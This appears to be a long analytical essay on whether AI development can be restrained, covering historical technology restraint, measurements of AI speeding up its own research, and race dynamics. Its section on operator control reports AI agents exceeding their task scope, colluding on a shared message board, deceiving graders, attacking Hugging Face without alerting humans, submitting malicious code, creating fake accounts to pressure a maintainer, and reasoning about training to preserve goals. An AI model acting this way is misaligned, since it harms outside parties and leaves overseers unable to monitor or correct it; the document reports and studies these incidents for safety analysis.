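However, AI Impacts doubts that this proves people can resist a strong temptation. Much of the benefit of more reactors would have been cleaner air for everybody, which a power company can't sell, so perhaps nobody who could have built many more wanted to badly enough.

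### The cases nobody remembers

These five cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Maas points out that people forget the weapons that states planned but never built. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". When people hear of such projects, they tend to assume that the weapons could never have worked. The remembered cases may therefore understate how common restraint is.

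Valuable technologies can go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace takes this as evidence that economic pressure is weaker than people think.

The record can also overstate how often restraint works. Maas's list includes projects that governments dropped because of their cost or because officials quarrelled, and these are weak evidence that societies can resist technologies they want. Some violations may also have stayed secret. Nobody has a full list of the technologies that people wanted and could have built, so we can't calculate a success rate. We can use past cases to refute the claim that restraint never works, but not to estimate the odds for AI.

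### How AI compares

In the table below, + marks a condition that makes restraint easier, − marks one that makes it harder, and ± marks a mixed case. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Who could build it | Would others notice a violation? | Military or commercial value | Substitute | Early disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | A small research community (+) | Often not (−) | Large but still distant (±) | Safer experiments (+) | None (−) |
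| **Heritable gene editing** | Many laboratories (−) | Perhaps only after a birth (−) | Small so far (+) | Embryo screening (+) | A scandal in 2018, no known injury (±) |
| **Nuclear weapons** | A few dozen states (+) | Tests yes, secret programmes not always (±) | Very high (−) | An ally's protection, for some (±) | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 (+) |
| **CFCs** | A limited number of chemical companies (+) | Yes, in the air (+) | Moderate (±) | Other chemicals (+) | The ozone hole, 1985 (+) |
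| **Civil nuclear power** | A few large firms and states (+) | Yes (+) | High, but spread across society (±) | Coal, gas and others (+) | Chernobyl, 1986 (+) |
| **Frontier AI** | A few companies (+) | Data centres yes, what they compute often not (±) | Very high (−) | Narrower AI, for some uses (±) | None comparable (−) |

Of the five cases, AI looks most like nuclear weapons, but it has had no early disaster to frighten people. CFCs and civil nuclear power share the best scores, yet every country agreed to give up CFCs and many still run nuclear power stations. Five cases are too few to tell how much each feature matters, and scientists paused recombinant DNA work even though there had been no disaster.

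Maas thinks several conditions that helped societies hold back past technologies are weaker for AI. Technologies were easier to abandon when they needed many years of work before they earned anything, or when a single institution controlled them. AI companies can sell each new model along the way. AI Impacts adds that an inspector can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Still, it expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track.

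Grace argues, more hopefully, that people have no reason to build an AI system that would ruin them, so restraint requires no sacrifice. But they will hold back for this reason only if they believe in the danger, and the leading developers disagree about how large it is.

People may also be able to tolerate less failure with AI than with nuclear technology. Two nuclear power plants produce roughly twice as much waste as one, and the world has survived nine nuclear-armed states. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, a treaty as effective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough.

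The comparison with AI is weakest because none of these five technologies did much of the work of developing itself. Diplomats took thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a treaty, but in that time people still had to invent any new CFCs. A country that cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty still needed human engineers to build each bomb. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but if AI systems do most AI research, a cheat's lead could grow while everyone else is still examining the evidence. Limits on use held back the development of nuclear power, but they might do less to slow AI companies that automate their own research.

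## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their models to write code, set up experiments and prepare training data for the next models. If a better model speeds this work up, its successor arrives sooner and can speed the work up further. The *AI 2027* scenario depends on this loop, but using computers to design computers is a similar loop and has not led to runaway progress. Runaway progress happens only if each round of improvement makes the next round quicker.

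### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple model from the economics of research shows what decides this. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much ability developers can get from a given number of chips, and let *R* be the research effort they put into improving it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to added effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software improve about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The larger β is, the more each improvement slows the next.

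While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, software improves at a steady rate. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though human researchers no longer limit it.

In an invented case, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of *A* takes twelve months. If λ is 0.75, the ratio is 1.5. The second doubling then takes ten months and the third eight and a half, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. Some physical limit would stop this first, but the change would still be enormous. If λ is 0.25, the ratio is 0.5, and the second doubling takes fourteen months and the third seventeen.

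Nobody knows the ratio for frontier AI. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied several kinds of software and found values on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from about 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The data come from research by humans on software much simpler than a frontier model, and they leave both a runaway and a slowdown possible.

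### Chips for experiments

AI researchers have to test new ideas, usually by training a model, which takes computing power. Research effort therefore depends on both labour and chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the two as about equally important, which makes *R* the square root of labour times the square root of chips.

If AI labour grows in proportion to *A* but the supply of chips stays fixed, *R* grows only with the square root of *A*. The growth rate of software then becomes *A*^(λ/2−β), which rises only if λ/β exceeds 2. Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 would exceed the earlier threshold of 1 but fall well short of 2.

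Even this version may overstate the loop's effect, because it assumes extra labour can make up for missing chips without limit. A million AI researchers sharing a few thousand chips would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If labour can replace experiments only up to a point, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort, and growth must eventually slow whatever λ and β are.

But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers learn to get the same information from a training run a tenth the size, they can run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. In the extreme case, where the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to *A*, the threshold goes back to 1. Companies also keep buying chips, though they have to wait for factories and data centres, which an AI system can't build overnight. The disagreement between Kokotajlo and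 Erdil about an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is largely about how far cleverness can replace experiments.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

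METR based its headline figure on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said they would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3.

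The interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's possible explanations for that gap are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

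Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by a return to the old pace. Unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and including them raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. People who see only the public models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

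AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that method, and one good invention can raise the pace for a while even if AI isn't speeding up its own development. At Anthropic, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But this guess is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

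Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on METR's word. METR does at least seem not to have set out to reach this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

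Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

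### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's chart, the horizon of the best recent models has doubled about every four months.

Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. METR says this is increasingly true of the tests in Anthropic's index. Evaluators can write longer tasks, but then they need to know how long a person would take, and few people will spend months on a test problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR had to estimate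 how long people would take on the longer tasks.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse at work requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for success, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but badly when nobody can tell for months whether a new research direction was a good choice.

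Even the original chart is easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both tenfold jumps look the same on the chart.

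Experiments on people at work have also had trouble measuring AI's effect. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI made software developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A year later, METR (2026) thought developers were probably getting a greater speed-up from AI, but a new trial gave only very weak evidence of its size. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

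Measures of AI progress have begun to diverge. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, broke from their earlier trend, while the Epoch index and METR's index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that, to explain the gap, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a company could get much better at training the underlying model without a matching jump in the model's test scores.

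### What AI can't yet do alone

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to FutureSearch, the company's documentation for its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, lists its warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different by the end of November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview. AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings and find bugs, but *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim this process runs on its own. The company released three more Gemini 4 models between the earlier report and the interview, so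 something may have changed. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and AI could be a major factor in the lab's progress without making that progress any faster than before.

Two other groups tested whether AI can do research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models fell short.

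Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own. Still, the experiment tested open-ended research, while most tests of AI research use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains.

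The gap also appears in companies' records of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with an extrapolation of METR's chart, which implied that by September 2026 the best models could do tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability. Naam's figures put the length in real work at roughly twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, and Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be ahead of both. These factors would need to have very large effects to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

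### How the findings fit together

METR measured how fast a company improves when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested AI working alone. An AI system with poor judgment can still be very useful to a researcher who has good judgment. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more. The researcher still decides which ideas to try and what the results mean.

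Both of METR's reports are also consistent with the failures in open-ended research. Models improve fastest at tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's index mostly contains such tasks. The rate on the index could double while models' ability to choose a good research question improves much less.

The arithmetic of research explains much of the rest, because a company can speed up its researchers a great deal without speeding up its overall progress very much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much faster research labour would have to become for the overall pace to double. A model's abilities grow through better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software normally supplies two thirds, it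 has to improve two and a half times as fast. Since experiments need chips as well as labour, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra gets four to nine times, which she then raises to about ten because a faster lab also uses up its easy ideas faster.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, saying the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR's early trial suggests that people are poor judges of this, and other evidence points to a smaller speedup. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In July, METR (2026) used the same kind of formula to calculate that eight times as much code would make research as a whole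 about 2.8 times faster (the square root of 8), if researchers used to spend half their time on coding and the code is as good as before. Help with other tasks would raise that figure.

By the same arithmetic, if AI made Google DeepMind's researchers twice as fast, software would improve about 1.4 times as fast and the company's overall pace would rise by about 20%. People might not notice that increase in a noisy index for months. Google DeepMind could therefore have found no significant speed-up even if AI was helping its researchers a lot.

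### From a doubled pace to a runaway

A company that improves its models at a constant pace, twice as fast as before, makes ten years of progress in five. A runaway would require the pace to keep rising. In the model above, that happens only if AI does all the research and λ/β exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2, or higher, depending on how much researchers need more chips.

Any work that only people can do also limits the speed-up. If a tenth of research time goes on decisions that AI can't make, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI finishes everything else instantly. Anything else that takes a fixed time in each round, such as a long training run or a company's self-imposed waiting period, limits the speed-up in the same way. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers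 described "signs of life".

Still, a doubled pace would be more worrying if it lasted. Suppose AI tripled the effective number of researchers once but gave no further help. Software would improve much faster at first, but the lab would reach the harder ideas sooner, and its pace would fall back towards the old rate. To stay at double speed without faster growth in chips, the lab would need more and more help from AI. If METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause, AI's contribution has probably been growing. That would happen in the early stage of a runaway, but also in a feedback loop that later runs short of chips or judgment.

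Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is very important for whether people can control the pace of AI, but it's hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The extrapolation also assumes that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to choosing what to research, which neither Epoch AI's test nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues supports yet.

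Even if the pace of AI development doubled only once and then stayed level, it would be harder for the benefits to arrive while people are still in control. In the invented example used earlier, people lose control of AI in year 12 and the benefits arrive in year 15. If AI development went twice as fast but clinical trials did not, people would lose control after six years and the benefits would arrive after twelve and a half, widening the gap from three years to six and a half.

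## Do AI systems stay under their operators' control?

A company that decides to slow its AI research needs its AI systems to comply, because they now do much of the work. Developers train models to respect limits. For risky tasks, they can also run models in sandboxes (sealed-off computers) and use other AI models to watch for misconduct. In July 2026, models went far beyond their instructions in tests of hacking ability at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Testers turn off many safeguards in such tests because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

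### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and without the internet. Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models.

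*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did instead. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some handed out jobs, and others risked failing their own exercise to run experiments for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

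The agents had already worked out how to get the hidden codes by cheating. But they had read that the grader would also check their method, so they sought data from Hugging Face that might help them fool it. OpenAI's grader checked only the code, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

Models write out their reasoning as they work, and these agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

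The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. They left their first message for one another on 12 May, during training, and a team at the company saw such messages later that month. The leaders who handled a system failure in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon built another after testing resumed. On 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until 19 July,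 after agents had broken into one of its research clusters. The company connected those agents with the Hugging Face attack a day later.

People could stop these agents once they tried. Some agents that lost their access simply waited for it to come back. Wijk and colleagues found that agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving the automated grader and getting past automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of hiding from humans. However, people failed to keep track of what the agents were doing, and Winner counted that knowledge as part of mastery over a technology.

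The incident can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it gives customers. OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and found that these could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even then, some break-ins could still happen when companies run enormous numbers of agents. OpenAI also says its current monitors, which are AI systems that read other models' reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. But it has improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so that result may overstate how well they work.

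The investigators also had to depend on AI. They had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on Sol, and the rest had run on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues caught Sol making errors and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a stranger's software

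AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise, in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants.

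According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Nobody was harmed. The Record reported that AISI accepted part of the blame, saying its test design had enabled the models' conduct "to some degree". Cyber Daily explains that the institute had set up the exercises incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

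In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise. That could have been an honest mistake. According to Axios, the institute did not yet know in August when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with no connection to the real internet.

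During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real, and let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside its task. But the additions did not lower its attack rate. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

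When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked much less often, in three of 25 runs. This suggests that it usually obeyed a clear order but failed to work out the same limit from the facts. That is a serious weakness because operators can't list every forbidden act in advance. Three failures in 25 is also a lot for such a clear order, although a model might obey more reliably if the order came directly from its user.

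Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because its clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, though they had little information about the training. Such reasoning can mislead monitors that read it, because it may contain an innocent explanation for misconduct. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct for this reason.

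Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The company found one case from January only in August, because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although the search relied partly on Claude and may have missed some.

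### Better behaviour or better guesses about the test?

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack an outsider, then ran eight models through them several times.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
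| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's lack of attacks is not very reassuring, since a more capable version might overcome the obstacles. Later OpenAI models did attack more often. Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi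 and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to the training.

A test can overstate the danger if the model thinks its surroundings are fake, because it may then do things it would not do to real people. It can also understate the danger if the model thinks its conduct is being tested and behaves better than usual. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. Even if the exercise was simulated, its attacks broke its instructions.

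Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. When OpenAI examined its staff's ordinary use of its models, it found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of cases. A model willing to harm victims it believes are simulated could therefore harm real ones, as happened in AISI's incident. So Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model labels the situation fake. Good conduct deserves less weight if the model has guessed the test's purpose.

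### Reasoning about training

Developers mostly correct a model's faults by training it further, rewarding the behavior they want. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

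A model can also misjudge what earns the reward. In an example from OpenAI, a model is tested on whether it will refuse dangerous instructions. It recognises that it is being tested, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience.

Researchers may struggle to find out what such a model is doing. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned about tests and rewards in such elaborate ways that its staff couldn't always tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model's written reasoning is still the best evidence available, and the AISI team says it couldn't have understood its incident without that reasoning. But nobody can fully verify that the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

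### Two readings of the same incidents

An optimist can point out that these failures did limited damage and taught developers a lot. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused some training and has begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible. Collingridge hoped for mistakes like these, which people could find and correct before they became ruinous. So far developers have been able to study their failures, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a first failure that would leave nobody to learn from it.

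On a pessimistic reading, the same faults would be disastrous in a more capable system. The Hugging Face attackers were trying to get a better score in an exercise and made little attempt to hide from people. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of such misconduct across all the major AI companies.

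The optimists are right about the harm, but "caught early" is too generous, because OpenAI's alarm went off almost ten weeks after the first message. The repairs may work. To find out, developers would have to see models behave well in situations they don't recognise as tests, and that becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

These incidents also weaken one argument that people can stay in control, which is that they can use each generation of AI to help control the next. Models assigned to watch other models seem able to catch a good deal of misbehavior. But agents with other jobs did not report their peers, and some took another agent's "go" as permission to continue. A company that hands its research to thousands of cooperating agents can't assume that any of them will warn it when something goes wrong.

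The speed of AI agents makes it harder for operators to stay in control. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and controlled large parts of its systems by 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm. If AI research accelerates, operators will need to notice problems much sooner just to keep the control they have now.

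## Can AI companies slow themselves down?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their work for safety reasons, and the heads of both companies asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. They asked because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically, as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

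The outcome depends on two more numbers, *µ* (mu) and *e*. A team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *µ*, so when *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams race with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how able it or its rival is. Both start at the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain exceeds this loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both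 teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, and the world faces a 50% chance of disaster. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's ability choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, halving the enmity would remove the danger.

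Teams that know more turn out to be more dangerous. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If every team knows the others' abilities, the strongest always wins, but when enmity is 1, its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up. If it led by 0.3 and chose a safety level above 0.3, the runner-up could overtake it while keeping some precautions, and would do so.

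More teams usually raise the danger as well. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With many teams, at least one will then probably be strong enough to win without taking risks.

Real companies release new AI models every few months instead of running a single race for one prize, and customers, courts and regulators can punish carelessness. Some safety work also makes a product better. Still, the race model predicts that companies in a close race will do little to hold back on their own, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. That prediction can be compared with how companies behave in 2026.

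### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that AI could cure most major diseases within years. But in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

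People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

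This is a good reason to value time more now, but a weaker reason for dismissing its value in 2023. Governments could have spent those years learning how to inspect AI companies, which doesn't require a dangerous model. Anthropic is also in the position Collingridge described. By the time researchers could learn much about the danger from its models, the company had investors to satisfy and close rivals to worry about.

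Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult and need government support.
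- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the industry. Companies can't rely on one another's promises to slow down unless someone can check that they are kept. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report still prevent outsiders from checking much for themselves.

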